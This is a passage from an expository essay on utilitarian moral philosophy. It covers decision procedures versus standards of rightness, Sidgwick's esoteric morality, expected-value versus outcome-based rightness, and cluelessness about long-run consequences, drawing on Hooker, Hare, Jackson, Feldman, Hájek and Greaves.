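The table leaves out how others respond to Ada once they know how she decides. Hooker argues that people would spend much of their effort protecting themselves, and would cooperate much less, if they expected their neighbours to break promises, steal or lie whenever those neighbours had convinced themselves it was for the best. If people relied on Ada less, so that each promise she kept was worth 8 units instead of 10, the slow, biased calculator's total would fall from 380 to 260.

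*Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) reports five studies testing whether people trust others less for reasoning like utilitarians. Participants learned how other people had answered moral dilemmas. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. Participants rated people who refused to sacrifice one person as more moral and trustworthy than those who approved of doing so, and preferred them as partners. They also trusted the people who refused more in economic games, where a participant can pass money to another player, who receives a multiple of it and decides how much to return.

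A much larger experiment gave a more mixed result. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Dilemmas and Trust in Leaders during a Global Health Crisis*, recruited 23,929 participants in 22 countries on six continents and asked them about leaders who gave either utilitarian or non-utilitarian answers to pandemic dilemmas. Some dilemmas concerned harming a few people to help more, for example by giving scarce ventilators to the young before the old. Others concerned impartiality, for example whether a country should keep medicines for its own citizens or send them wherever they would do the most good. The researchers measured trust by asking participants about it directly (17,591 people) and by having them vote on which leader should control a charitable donation that the leader could partly keep (12,638 people). On both measures, participants trusted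 leaders less when they endorsed harming some to help others and more when they endorsed impartial help.

The universal standard supports both kinds of answer, so these results suggest that people distrust a willingness to harm individuals for the greater good rather than utilitarians as such. That gives utilitarians a reason to treat rules against harming people as firmer than rules about whom to help. The experiments measured trust in people who announced their answers to rare and dramatic choices, but did not test whether those people were less reliable. A reputation for breaking ordinary promises might reduce trust more than an opinion about trolley problems does.

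### Archangels, proles and the sophisticated consequentialist

Even if people do better by following rules most of the time, they still need to know where the rules come from and when to reconsider them. The British philosopher R. M. Hare addressed this in *Moral Thinking* (1981) with two imaginary characters. The archangel knows everything relevant, thinks with superhuman speed and has no human weaknesses such as partiality to himself. He never needs a rule, and in Ada's place he would reach the 600 units in the top row of the table. The prole has these weaknesses to an extreme degree and can only follow principles he has learned from others. Hare thought real people resemble both, to differing degrees and at different times.

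Hare therefore separated two levels of moral thinking. On the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles and have the feelings that go with them, such as guilt at breaking a promise. On the critical level, they choose those principles and settle conflicts between them. The best principles are those whose acceptance brings people's conduct closest to what an archangel would choose. Hare also warned against moving to the critical level under pressure, when people are least like archangels. It is better to consider whether the rule about promises is a good one beforehand, in a calm moment.

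Eggleston stresses that such principles differ from a shopper's tips for finding the tastiest tomato. Someone who treats honesty as a tip will drop it once convinced that a lie would do more good, whereas someone with the best decision method values honesty for its own sake and feels guilty about lying, even though utilitarianism holds that honesty matters only because of its effects. Williams's objection to Sidgwick also applies to this double attitude. When the utilitarian reflects calmly, she has to view her deepest loyalties as useful devices, and she may then find it hard to go on feeling them as loyalties.

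In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), the American philosopher Peter Railton asked whether living by a consequentialist morality estranges people from their own feelings and from each other, and whether that makes such theories self-defeating. He answered by describing a sophisticated consequentialist, who, as *The Alienation Objection* explains, is committed to living an objectively consequentialist life without being especially concerned to think like a consequentialist. In one of Railton's examples, Juan and his wife Linda live apart because of their jobs. When she seems depressed, he buys a ticket to visit her, although the money would do more good if given to a famine charity. Juan goes because he loves her, but he would try to change the way he lives if he came to think it was morally indefensible.

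Cocking and Oakley (1995) object that the problem remains, because relationships are distinguished by the conditions under which a person would end them as well as by the person's everyday motives. Juan never thinks about total welfare when he visits Linda, but he would be ready to leave if their marriage stopped serving it. If Linda learned this, she might feel that his commitment to her was only provisional.

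Most people would give up a friendship if they discovered that it required serious cruelty to others, and nobody thinks less of them as friends for that. Juan's commitment to his marriage could have a similar limit. Being ready to leave as soon as some other use of his time would do slightly more good is different, and a utilitarian has grounds for not having that readiness, because it would make marriages like Juan's rarer and worse. Juan might therefore stay in a marriage that is, by the universal standard, not quite the best use of his life.

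*The Alienation Objection* describes how some utilitarians avoid the double attitude by treating direct concern for particular people as already part of utilitarian motivation. Total welfare consists of the welfare of individuals, so Juan can care about the total by caring about his wife, Linda, and about everyone else. This removes the suspicion that he cares about a sum instead of his wife, but it does not explain why he may care more for her than for a stranger. To explain that, he still needs the distinction between a standard and a decision method.

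### Whether a standard nobody uses is idle

Cekić, a philosopher at the University of Belgrade, objects to Bales that a standard can look pointless if people should hardly ever use it in deciding. He quotes James Griffin, who says that health is a sensible criterion for doctors because they can achieve it, directly or indirectly, but that a criterion may be so far beyond human abilities that it loses its point even as a criterion. Bales had foreseen that people expect help from a moral theory. He answered that people who know what makes acts right at least know what to look for, and can use that knowledge to judge rules and moral codes.

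Cekić thinks this reply brings back the calculations that Bales wanted to avoid. To know that one rule is better than another, someone has to estimate and compare consequences, and Bales did not explain why this should be easier for whole classes of acts than for single ones.

Choosing a rule might be easier than judging each act separately. Ada can choose one rule for all hundred promises. Even if choosing it uses up 20 units of welfare, she ends up with 540, compared with 500 from slow calculation. She can also choose before she knows which promises she will want to break, so her bias has less influence. And for some rules there are records to consult. A government choosing between two speed limits can compare deaths and journey times on many roads, whereas a driver approaching a bend has no such records. These advantages differ from rule to rule, and for many moral rules nobody has comparable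 data. So unless people can at least roughly tell better rules from worse ones, Bales's distinction does not protect the standard from the complaint that it is impractical.

Cekić also argues that a utilitarian who knows for sure that a method will not lead to the best outcome must abandon it, because she can now apply the criterion directly. If she sticks to the method anyway, it has become a new criterion. One answer is that people feel sure much more often than they are right. Ada was confident about each of the thirty promises that she wrongly broke. But some cases will be as clear as they seem, and human fallibility does not answer Cekić's objection in those cases.

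Hooker gives a case in which the standard and the way of deciding conflict. Your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday, and you did. The rules that utilitarians recommend forbid lying except to prevent a disaster, so you tell the truth, which annoys her and sours relations between you. Suppose you could have foreseen that she would never discover a lie and that lying would be better for everybody. Then you followed the method that act utilitarians recommend but acted wrongly by their standard. Hooker adds that judging acts by their expected rather than actual consequences makes such conflicts rarer but does not remove them.

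Act utilitarians reply that how to decide, whether an act was right, and whether to blame someone are separate questions. People should use the decision method that produces the most welfare. An act is right only if no alternative would have produced more welfare, and people should blame someone only if doing so would do good. Hooker grants that this combination is consistent but finds it very hard to believe. It allows that people might rightly blame someone who followed the recommended method, and even someone who also did the right act, as long as the blame had good effects. In ordinary thinking, to call an act wrong is to say that the agent deserves blame unless there is an excuse.

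The utilitarian has to give up part of the ordinary meaning of "wrong". Smart had already done so when he judged a blacksmith's carelessness with a nail very wrong but hardly blameworthy. If you told your boss the truth, an act utilitarian may say that you acted wrongly and that everyone should be glad you are the kind of person who tells the truth. This verdict is coherent, but it is no longer a reproach. Hooker prefers to let the rules determine what is right, a view called rule consequentialism.

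Another of Hooker's examples shows that Bales's test, which favours methods that reliably pick out right acts, needs correcting. One method leads a person to 990 acts that are the best available and ten that are disastrous. Another leads to a thousand acts, each slightly less good than the best. Bales's test favours the first method, since the second never picks the right act, but the second may produce much more welfare. A utilitarian should therefore judge methods by the welfare they produce, as in Ada's table, and not by how often they lead to the right act.

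### Whether the standard should be a secret

Utilitarians may also have reason to hide the standard from other people, or even to stop believing it themselves. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit called a theory self-effacing if it implies that everyone should try to believe some other theory. As an extreme case, he imagined that Satan rules the universe and makes anyone who believes the best theory suffer for it. This would make the belief harmful without making the theory false, unless morality is only a shared code. Parfit thought that consequentialism would at most be partly self-effacing, so that some people would do better to believe something else while others continued to accept it. If everyone gave it up, nobody would be left to notice when changed circumstances made the replacement harmful.

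Sidgwick had reached a similar conclusion by asking when a utilitarian may make an exception to a useful rule. Some exceptions hold for everyone. If it is right to lie about one's vote after a secret ballot, because secrecy is the point of the ballot, then it is right for all voters, and the exception is really a more refined rule. Other exceptions, like that of the Frenchman who heated his rooms in wartime, work only while few people make them. Common sense already allows some of these. For example, it accepts that a few people choose celibacy, although humanity would die out if everyone did, because most people will go on wanting to marry.

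Lying is different, in Sidgwick's view. People still want to marry when they know that celibacy is permissible, but their feeling against lying would fade if everyone accepted that people may lie when they like. In a society of enlightened utilitarians, nobody could justify a lie by saying that few others would tell one, because the others would reason in the same way. In actual society, where most people keep to the rule for other reasons, occasionally breaking it in secret might do more good than harm. Sidgwick therefore accepted that it may be right to do in secret, or to recommend in private, what it would be wrong to do or recommend openly. He saw that ordinary people would reject this idea and thought it useful that they should, so he added, in a published textbook, that "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric".

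He also qualified it heavily. He thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that a private exception would do no harm, and that habitual concealment makes a person less truthful. Where one profession's rules had become looser than everyone else's, he expected a utilitarian usually to side with the general rule, since such relaxations mostly serve the convenience of those who benefit from them.

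Critics have objected more to the kind of society that secret lies suggest than to the occasional lie itself. Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams, introducing the collection *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982), used the name "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors, for an outlook in which a utilitarian elite manages a population that does not share its beliefs. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), ruled out principles that work only while most people are ignorant of them. His publicity condition requires people choosing principles for their society to consider what would happen if everyone accepted those principles and knew that everyone else did.

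Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They hold that consequentialists cannot avoid his conclusion, because an act's consequences can depend on whether others know about it. They also use the conclusion to answer the many people who reject consequentialism because they disapprove of some acts it permits. Sidgwick had pointed out that it may be best for one person to do an act and for everyone else to condemn it. The disapproval may then be a useful disposition, but not evidence that the act is wrong.

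Defenders of this explanation of disapproval could use it to dismiss almost any intuition that counts against their theory. To avoid that, they would have to show in each case that the disapproval is useful and that people would feel it even if the act were right. Hooker replied to them in *Publicity in Morality* (2010) that moral rules must be suitable for teaching, for open acknowledgement and for justifying one's conduct to others. Someone who must hide the principle he acts on cannot use it to justify himself to the people it affects. Defenders of Sidgwick can accept this account of moral rules but deny that the universal standard is one.

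Whoever is right about that, secret exceptions remain dangerous in practice. To act on one, a person has to decide that she is among the few whom the ordinary rule does not bind, and that nobody will find out. These calculations are slow and biased, like the ones that made Ada do worse than she would have by following her rule. People who knew what Ada was doing could at least correct her.

Utilitarians can get much of what they want from Sidgwick's doctrine without secrecy. In *The Life You Can Save* (2009), Singer argues that well-off people ought to give far more to the global poor than almost any of them do. But he asks financially comfortable readers for roughly 5 per cent of their income, because he expects a modest public standard to raise more money than a demanding one. He explains this reasoning in the same book, so readers can follow the rule while knowing that his argument supports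 giving more.

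## Whether the right act depends on what happens or on what could be known

Suppose Singer had good reason to ask his readers for only 5 per cent, but his advice turned out to leave the global poor worse off. Utilitarians disagree about whether he would have acted wrongly. Separating the standard from the way people decide does not resolve this, because the disagreement is about the standard itself.

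On outcome-based rightness, an act is right if no alternative open to the agent would in fact have led to more total welfare. On evidence-based rightness, an act is right if no alternative had a higher expected value, given the evidence the agent had when choosing. The expected value of an act a works like the expected utility of a lottery in Harsanyi's theorem, except that it counts total welfare:

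EV(a) = Σ Pr(O(i) | a) × V(O(i))

Here O(i) is a possible outcome, V(O(i)) is the total welfare in that outcome, and Pr(O(i) | a) is its probability, on the agent's evidence, if the agent does a. *Elements and Types of Utilitarianism* compares a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives with a 50% chance of saving 150. The expected values are 100 and 75 lives, so on evidence-based rightness one should take the 10% chance. Feldman (2006) points out in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* that the term "expected value" is slightly misleading, because it is not the amount anyone expects. In this example, taking the 10% chance will save either 1,000 people or nobody, not 100.

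Evidence-based rightness also differs from judging people by what they foresaw or intended. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an inattentive father feeds his children a rotten hamburger, and they fall ill. He did not foresee this, but he could easily have noticed the rot, so he acted wrongly on the evidence-based view. His wife would also act wrongly if she noticed the rot and served the meat anyway, hoping nobody would get sick. Their son, who is too young to know that rotten meat makes people ill, does nothing wrong if he gives some to his sister. On outcome-based rightness, all three act wrongly if someone falls ill as a result.

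### A doctor who knows that her act is not the best

In many cases the two views differ only in hindsight. Suppose a woman buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes and kills the teenager. Defenders of outcome-based rightness can call this blameless wrongdoing, as with Smart's blacksmith. Their view also implies that a reckless act can be right, as when a doctor treats a chronic runny nose with a drug that has a 1% chance of curing it and otherwise kills, and the patient happens to recover.

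Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991) defends evidence-based rightness and presents a case in which the two views conflict before anyone acts. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for her patient John. Drug A will relieve his condition but not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Assume that relief is worth 80, a complete cure 100 and death −1000.

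| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | −1000 | −450 |
| C | −1000 | 100 | −450 |

The expected value of B is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1000) = −450, and C has the same expected value. Jill should clearly give A. Yet she knows that A would not turn out best, because whichever of B and C is the cure would do better. If the right act is the one that would actually turn out best, she can be certain that giving A is wrong. To have the best chance of acting rightly by that standard, she would have to give B or C and accept an even chance of killing John.

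This would be true even if she thought B was probably the cure. If she were 95% sure, B's expected value would be only 45, and she would have to be more than 98% sure before B became the better choice.

"Blameless wrongdoing" is a less convincing description of Jill's choice than of the bus ticket purchase. The woman who bought the ticket is excused because she did not know that her act would turn out badly. Jill would know that her act was wrong, and everyone would praise her for it.

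Jill would want to know which drug is the cure, and a colleague who knew would tell her to give it. Defenders of outcome-based rightness can take this as a sign that she cares about what is actually best, but evidence-based rightness can explain both facts too. If a test could identify the cure, testing and then giving the right drug would have an expected value of 100, so she should run the test unless it would reduce welfare by more than 20 units. If a reliable colleague tells her that B is the cure, her evidence changes, and giving B becomes the act with the highest expected value.

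### Whether anyone can do what would turn out best

Another objection to outcome-based rightness appeals to the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that people have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. Someone who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child. In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism* (1997), Frances Howard-Snyder argued that outcome-based rightness, which she called objective consequentialism, conflicts with this principle. She imagined that something important, such as another person's career, depends on her beating the world-class chess player Anatoly Karpov. She knows how to move the pieces, so she can make each move in some sequence that would beat him. But she does not know which sequence it is, so she cannot beat him.

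Andrić (2016), in *Is Objective Consequentialism Compatible with the Principle that "Ought" Implies "Can"?*, summarises the argument roughly as follows:

1. On outcome-based rightness, you ought to produce the best consequences in every situation.
2. In some situations, you cannot produce the best consequences.
3. You ought to do something only if you can do it.
4. So in some situations it is not true that you ought to produce the best consequences.
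5. So outcome-based rightness is false.

The second premise depends on what "can" means. Howard-Snyder held that the relevant sense is the one that matters for moral responsibility. In that sense, you can do something only if choosing to do it would make you very likely to succeed. Choosing to beat Karpov does not make a weak chess player likely to beat him, and choosing to produce the best consequences is even less likely to succeed. A critic might object that a weak player who wins by a fluke must have been able to win. Howard-Snyder replied that even if this were granted, outcome-based rightness would have only about one chance in a billion of being true.

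Erik Carlson (1999), in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism*, argued against the second premise with the example of a safe that opens when someone dials 448-961-5237. You can dial any ten-digit number, including this one, and dialling it would open the safe. Carlson concluded that, in a sense, you can open the safe even if you do not know the combination. Andrić thinks this attributes abilities too readily. Borrowing an example from Eric Wiland, he notes that you cannot write an article explaining how to cure AIDS, although you could press the right keys in the right order. If pressing the keys were enough, common-sense morality would require you to write the article, and it does not.

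Carlson also attacked the first premise. Outcome-based rightness requires only a particular act that has the best consequences, such as dialling 448-961-5237, even if you cannot perform acts of the type "producing the best consequences" at will. In Jill's case, it requires her to hand over the bottle that contains the cure, which she can easily do.

Andrić reports that Howard-Snyder replied, in her *Response to Carlson and Qizilbash* (1999), that the theory would then consist of an enormous list of duties with nothing in common: one person must move a pawn, another must check her email and a third must take two steps to the left. Andrić answers that the general formula unites the list by explaining why each act is a duty, although nobody has a separate duty to "do whatever is best". A doctor's duties to give insulin to one patient and penicillin to another would also look arbitrary to anyone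 who did not know that each drug is what the patient needs.

Andrić's reply succeeds against the argument as Howard-Snyder stated it, because the agent can perform every act on the list. In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism: A Comment* (1999), Mozaffar Qizilbash also thought she had underrated the defence that the theory applies only to acts people can perform. He nevertheless believed that other arguments from "ought" implies "can" discredit objective consequentialism and cause problems for its subjective rival.

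The reply does not help Jill, who can give the cure but does not know which bottle contains it. Andrić himself thinks that cases like hers ultimately refute the view that rightness depends on outcomes. Howard-Snyder's argument is therefore most persuasive as an argument about knowledge, namely that a conscientious person should be able, at least in principle, to identify their duty.

### Whether expected value is any easier to find

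Anyone who rejects outcome-based rightness because people can't apply it needs an alternative that they can apply. Evidence-based rightness seems to be one, since Jill needed only a line of arithmetic to work out that she should give A. Feldman argues that it seems easy to apply because the example is simple.

To find the act with the highest expected value, a real doctor would first have to list her alternatives. Feldman found that doctors in the United States could prescribe at least 24,000 drugs, which makes about 288 million possible pairs, before considering doses. For each alternative, she would have to list every way the world might go if she chose it, with a value and a probability for each. In one outcome Feldman imagines, the doctor prescribes aspirin, and the patient loses the bottle, takes another painkiller, has an upset stomach, feels much better in the morning and conceives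 a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. The doctor has no idea what value or probability to assign to this outcome. Her patient would die before she could finish the calculation.

Applying the outcome-based view of rightness requires knowing the one outcome each act would have, while the evidence-based view requires knowing all the outcomes each act might have and their probabilities. Feldman concludes that people who give up the outcome-based view because it is impractical should not adopt the evidence-based view instead.

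Smart had already conceded that people often cannot assign numerical probabilities. He thought they could manage with the rough estimates they use when looking after their own interests, and could toss a penny when they could not make even a rough estimate. Feldman objects that those who think rightness depends on actual outcomes may use rough estimates too.

But a rough estimate of which act would turn out best differs from a rough estimate of which act has the highest expected value. If Jill estimates which drug would turn out best, she will give B or C, since she knows A is not the best. If she roughly weighs the possible results by how likely they are, she will give A. Her reasoning could be as rough as "B or C might kill him, and A is nearly as good as a cure".

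She also doesn't need most of the numbers on Feldman's list. Alan Hájek (2024) notes in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that people can often tell that one option has a higher expectation than another without knowing either figure. Someone who drives across the city after rush hour instead of during it knows that the expected journey is shorter, though she may have no idea how long it is. Feldman is right that calculating expected values is not a general method for making moral choices, but a person can use expected value to compare a few serious options without doing the whole calculation.

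Feldman also denies that expected value determines whom to blame. In one of his cases, a doctor who has been drinking gives up on his calculations, hands the patient the first bottle he finds in a drawer, and by luck chooses the treatment with the highest expected value. In another, a careful doctor checks her sums twice, but a burst of solar radiation makes her calculator give the wrong answer. Under evidence-based rightness, the drunk doctor acted rightly and the careful one wrongly, yet only the drunk doctor deserves blame. A utilitarian who adopts evidence-based rightness therefore needs a separate account of blame.

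### Whether there are facts about acts nobody did

If the rightness of an act depends on what happens, judging it means comparing what someone did with what she could have done instead. The philosopher David Lyons notes in *The Moral Opacity of Utilitarianism* that people can carry out only one of the alternatives, so some of the consequences that matter will never happen. This makes the comparison hard to check. Hájek argues that for long-run consequences there may be no fact to check.

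Suppose you helped an old woman across the street instead of going to the pub. Going to the pub had no consequences, because you did not go. If only the consequences of real acts counted, helping her would automatically have had the best consequences, and also the worst. If rightness depends on outcomes, it must therefore depend on what would have happened if you had gone to the pub.

Hájek first supposes that some events are matters of chance. If you had gone to the pub, the next coin that someone tossed might have landed heads or might have landed tails, so he thinks it is false that it would have landed heads and also false that it would have landed tails. The same goes for which sperm would have fertilised which egg, and so for who would have been born and how well their lives would have gone. One could instead follow the philosopher Robert Stalnaker and hold that such claims are neither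 true nor false. On either view, we cannot use them to show that helping the old woman was better.

Suppose instead that the state of the world at one time fixes everything that follows. "If you had gone to the pub" still leaves open whether you would have arrived 17 or 18 milliseconds after a given second, and that difference could change who is born later. One could specify the exact arrival time, but nobody can choose to arrive at one millisecond rather than the next. Hájek calls this problem clumsiness, and it would remain even if God told you which millisecond was best. Even a complete description of your movements would leave out the rest of the world, which also affects what happens next.

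Some philosophers reply that there is always a fact about what would have happened, although we can never know it. They compare it to a fact about the future, since "this coin will land heads" may be true before anyone tosses the coin. Hájek answers that we can usually wait and see whether a prediction comes true, and an ordinary event will make it true or false. Nothing ordinary, he says, could make it true that a coin nobody tossed would have landed heads. His opponents have to accept an immense number of such facts, each independent of everything that actually happens.

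Hájek's argument is strongest against precise, long-range claims. He accepts that it goes against common sense to deny that the old woman would have been happier for a few minutes if you had helped her. Likewise, Jill can sensibly say afterwards that drug B would have cured John. But nobody can sensibly make such a claim about the total welfare that would have existed until the end of time, and the universal standard is about that total.

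Hájek proposes replacing claims about what would have happened with probabilities, which exist even for acts that nobody does. Even if you didn't go to the pub, there was a chance that a coin would land heads given that you went. Small differences also affect chances much less than they affect outcomes. The result of a toss may depend on exactly how someone flicks the coin, but the chance of heads is one half for almost any ordinary toss. So arriving a millisecond later would hardly affect which option had the higher expected value.

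He offers two versions. In the objective version, the probabilities are chances, which exist in the world whether or not anyone knows them. In the subjective version, they are the agent's degrees of belief, or those an ideally rational person would have. On the objective version, if the chemistry of the drugs and John's body already ensures that B will cure him, the chance that it will is 1, and Jill ought to give it although she cannot know this. Only a probability that reflects her evidence supports giving A.

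### Whether "right" has two senses

*Elements and Types of Utilitarianism* suggests that the two views are not rivals. The act that is actually best is "objectively right", the act that is best in expectation is "subjectively right", and the argument over which is really right may be a dispute about words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who prescribes the pill that any responsible doctor would choose. The pill harms the patient, who has a previously unknown virus. In these terms, prescribing it was objectively wrong but subjectively right.

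People need both judgements. If Jill learns after John's treatment that B would have cured him, she has no reason to blame herself, but she should give B to the next patient like him. Doctors who judged treatments only by whether they had been reasonable to try would never find out which ones worked.

But distinguishing the two senses does not settle what to do when they conflict. In *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, Muñoz and Spencer argue against treating the objective "ought" as the real one and the subjective "ought" as a substitute for people who do not know what the objective one requires. They rely on a monotonicity principle, roughly that if you ought to do something, you also ought to do whatever doing it necessarily involves. Whichever drug is the cure, giving it involves giving either B or C. Jill therefore knows that she objectively ought to give B or C, yet she ought not to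 act on that knowledge.

When someone has to choose, evidence-based rightness should take priority. The universal standard keeps its ranking of outcomes by total welfare, which supplies the values V in the expected-value formula. Hájek's argument does not threaten this ranking, since one can say which of two fully described worlds contains more welfare without saying which of them some act would have produced. But the claim that the best act is whichever one leads to the best outcome has to change. As Lyons points out, someone could follow the revised principle perfectly and still fail to maximise welfare, because a justified estimate can be mistaken.

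Views that judge an act by the available evidence give up objectivity in the sense of depending on actual outcomes, but they can keep it in the sense of being mind-independent. Feldman describes the expected value of an act on a given body of evidence as "an objective matter of fact", which is why the drunk doctor could choose the option with the highest expected value by luck. Giving A is right for Jill but would be wrong for a colleague who had seen test results showing that B was the cure. The difference depends on their evidence rather than on opinion, just as the shortest route to Rome depends on where you start.

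This answer requires probabilities based on evidence, not just on what the agent believes. Otherwise a doctor who became certain in a dream that B was the cure would act rightly by giving it. Hájek also denies that any beliefs will do as long as they obey the laws of probability, because "not anything goes when it comes to morality". But evidence does not always support a particular probability. Jill's evidence makes B and C equally likely to be the cure, but it may give no definite probability to what John's great-grandchildren will do. If such remote possibilities matter enough, there may be no fact about which of her options has the highest expected value.

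## What remains of the standard when long-run effects cannot be estimated

Jill has good evidence about her three drugs but none about John's great-grandchildren, whose lives could matter far more to total welfare than his recovery. G. E. Moore faced this problem in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Like the utilitarians, he judged acts by their total results, although he did not think pleasure was the only good. In chapter 5, he observed that nobody guides a choice by forecasts that go beyond a few centuries. People usually think they have acted rationally if they expect a balance of good within a few years, months or days. But an act may affect the universe for all time, so choosing by its near effects makes sense only if the later ones will not generally reverse the balance. Moore called this a "large postulate" and said that people's ignorance of the far future gave them no right to assume it.

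Moore hoped someone could justify the assumption that an act's distant effects will not usually reverse the balance of good we can foresee, by showing that effects fade. As time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that would have been the same whatever one did, until an act's own effects are only "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area". Most things of great value are not small, scattered changes like these, so the late effects of two acts probably differ little in value. Moore thought that without a proof of this kind, nobody had any rational ground for calling one act even probably right and another wrong.

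Smart hoped that an act's effects fade over time like ripples on a pond, but Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that they do not. Suppose someone stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Both of them are then in slightly different places for the rest of the day, and they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and the difference in timing almost certainly changes which child it is. Everything that child does is partly an effect of helping the old lady. The number of people who owe their existence to the act grows with each generation.

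We can't assume that an act's good and bad later effects will cancel out. Suppose an act has a hundred later effects, each equally likely to raise or lower total welfare by 1 unit, independently of the others. Most of the gains and losses will offset each other, but the total will still differ from zero by about 8 units on average. With ten thousand effects, the average difference will be about 80. Greaves points out that this difference grows with the square root of the number of effects, so the more effects there are, the less likely the remainder is to be smaller than the benefit to the old lady. She concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that the act that looks better will turn out better.

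### Lenman's bandit

In *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, Lenman (2000) uses this ignorance as an objection to consequentialism. He imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, a century before Christ, who has killed everyone in a village except one pregnant woman. On a whim, the bandit spares her, and one of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. Even though Hitler descended from her, nobody can know whether sparing her was a mistake, because other people would have lived if she had died, and one of them might have been worse than Hitler.

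*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) gives a similar example that may be true. The priest Max Tremmel reported that Johann Kühberger, his predecessor as director of music at Passau cathedral, had saved the young Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If so, everyone whose acts influenced whether Kühberger's parents met also influenced the history of the twentieth century.

Lenman's argument runs roughly as follows. The first three steps follow MIT's *Notes on Lenman*, a handout for an ethics course.

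1. Acts that affect who comes into existence usually have enormous effects that nobody can trace, and so do acts that lead to them.
2. Many of the most important acts, such as killing or having a child, affect who comes into existence, and many trivial acts lead to such acts.
3. So the foreseeable effects of these acts are a drop in the ocean of their total effects.
4. According to consequentialism, whether an act is right depends on all its effects.
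5. So consequentialists have almost no idea which acts are right.
6. An adequate moral theory must be able to guide people.
7. So consequentialism is not an adequate moral theory.

Some defenders reject the sixth step. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument with scepticism about the external world. Most philosophers who believe in a world independent of their minds keep that belief even though they cannot refute the sceptic, and Dorsey thinks consequentialists are in no worse a position. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, adds that the question of what matters comes before whether people can reliably track it.

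These replies protect the universal standard's ranking of outcomes, as the earlier comparison with truth did, but they do not help the bandit decide what to do. To help with that decision, defenders have to show that the fifth step is false, and that people who cannot foresee an act's total effects may still have good evidence about which act is better in expectation.

### Ignorance that cancels and ignorance that does not

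Greaves agrees that nobody knows which act will turn out best, but she denies that this matters in cases like the old lady's, provided people judge acts by expected value. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible counterpart in which leaving her at the kerb does. If the two stories are equally probable, they add nothing to the difference in expected value, so the foreseeable benefit decides which act is better. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. The later effects of the two acts will almost certainly differ in value, but the expected difference is zero, just as the sum of ten thousand random gains and losses will probably be far from zero but is equally likely to be above or below it.

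This reasoning relies on some form of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when the evidence gives no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejects the principle, as many philosophers do, because it can give contradictory probabilities. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that its cover has a single colour. The principle gives red a probability of one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much less if they are red, blue, green, yellow and so on.

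Greaves replies that this shows only that the principle needs restricting. To infer from a medical trial how likely a drug is to work, researchers must assume prior probabilities, and they usually spread these evenly. Someone who refused to reason this way would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice. In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), Mason likewise argues that people need the principle in practical reasoning, although she admits she cannot defend it independently. Nobody has yet said exactly how to restrict it, and *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and harder cases fails.

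The bandit's choice is harder than the old lady's even if the line does hold. Sparing a pregnant woman predictably leads to more people, and the bandit cannot use symmetry to judge whether a larger population is better in the long run. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, where some evidence suggests that the unforeseen effects of one act will tend to be much better, other evidence suggests the same of the alternative, and it is unclear how to weigh the two.

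Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. Independent evaluators have ranked it highly based on estimates of how many young children's deaths it prevents. But the children it saves will live for decades and have children, and a fall in child deaths also changes how many children other families decide to have. So it is uncertain how much the nets increase the population, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether an increase would be good. Some critics also worry that when foreign donors pay for health care, citizens put less pressure on their own governments to provide it. The arguments that the world is overpopulated and the arguments that it is underpopulated are not symmetric, so the fact that both are inconclusive does not make the probability of either one half.

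Suppose a donation brings a sure gain of 1 unit and also has a long-run effect of either +1000 or −1000, while not donating has a value of 0. If p is the probability that the long-run effect is good, the expected value of donating is

1 + 1000p − 1000(1 − p) = 2000p − 999.

| Probability of the good effect | Expected value of donating |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | −199 |
| 0.499 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.501 | 3 |
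| 0.6 | 201 |

In a simple case, p is 0.5 and the sure gain makes donating better than doing nothing. In a complex case, the evidence may support any value of p from 0.4 to 0.6, so the expected value of donating could be anywhere from −199 to +201, and we cannot tell whether donating is better than doing nothing. Even if the range is only 0.499 to 0.501, the expected value could be positive or negative. The sure gain is so small that it can decide the matter only if the evidence fixes p almost exactly.

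### Choosing with a range of probabilities

One answer is that a rational person has to settle on some probability. If Ada settles on 0.52, donating has an expected value of 41 and she should donate. If Ben settles on 0.48, donating has an expected value of −39 and he should not. Greaves allows that this answer may be correct. But Ada and Ben have the same evidence, so their duties differ because of an arbitrary choice, and evidence-based rightness was supposed to rule out such differences.

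The alternative is to represent a person's beliefs by the set of all probabilities that the evidence allows. Mogensen combines this with the maximality rule, under which an act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability in the set. Under this rule, Ada may donate or not. A stricter rule would permit only acts that are best on every probability in the set, and it would forbid both donating and not donating.

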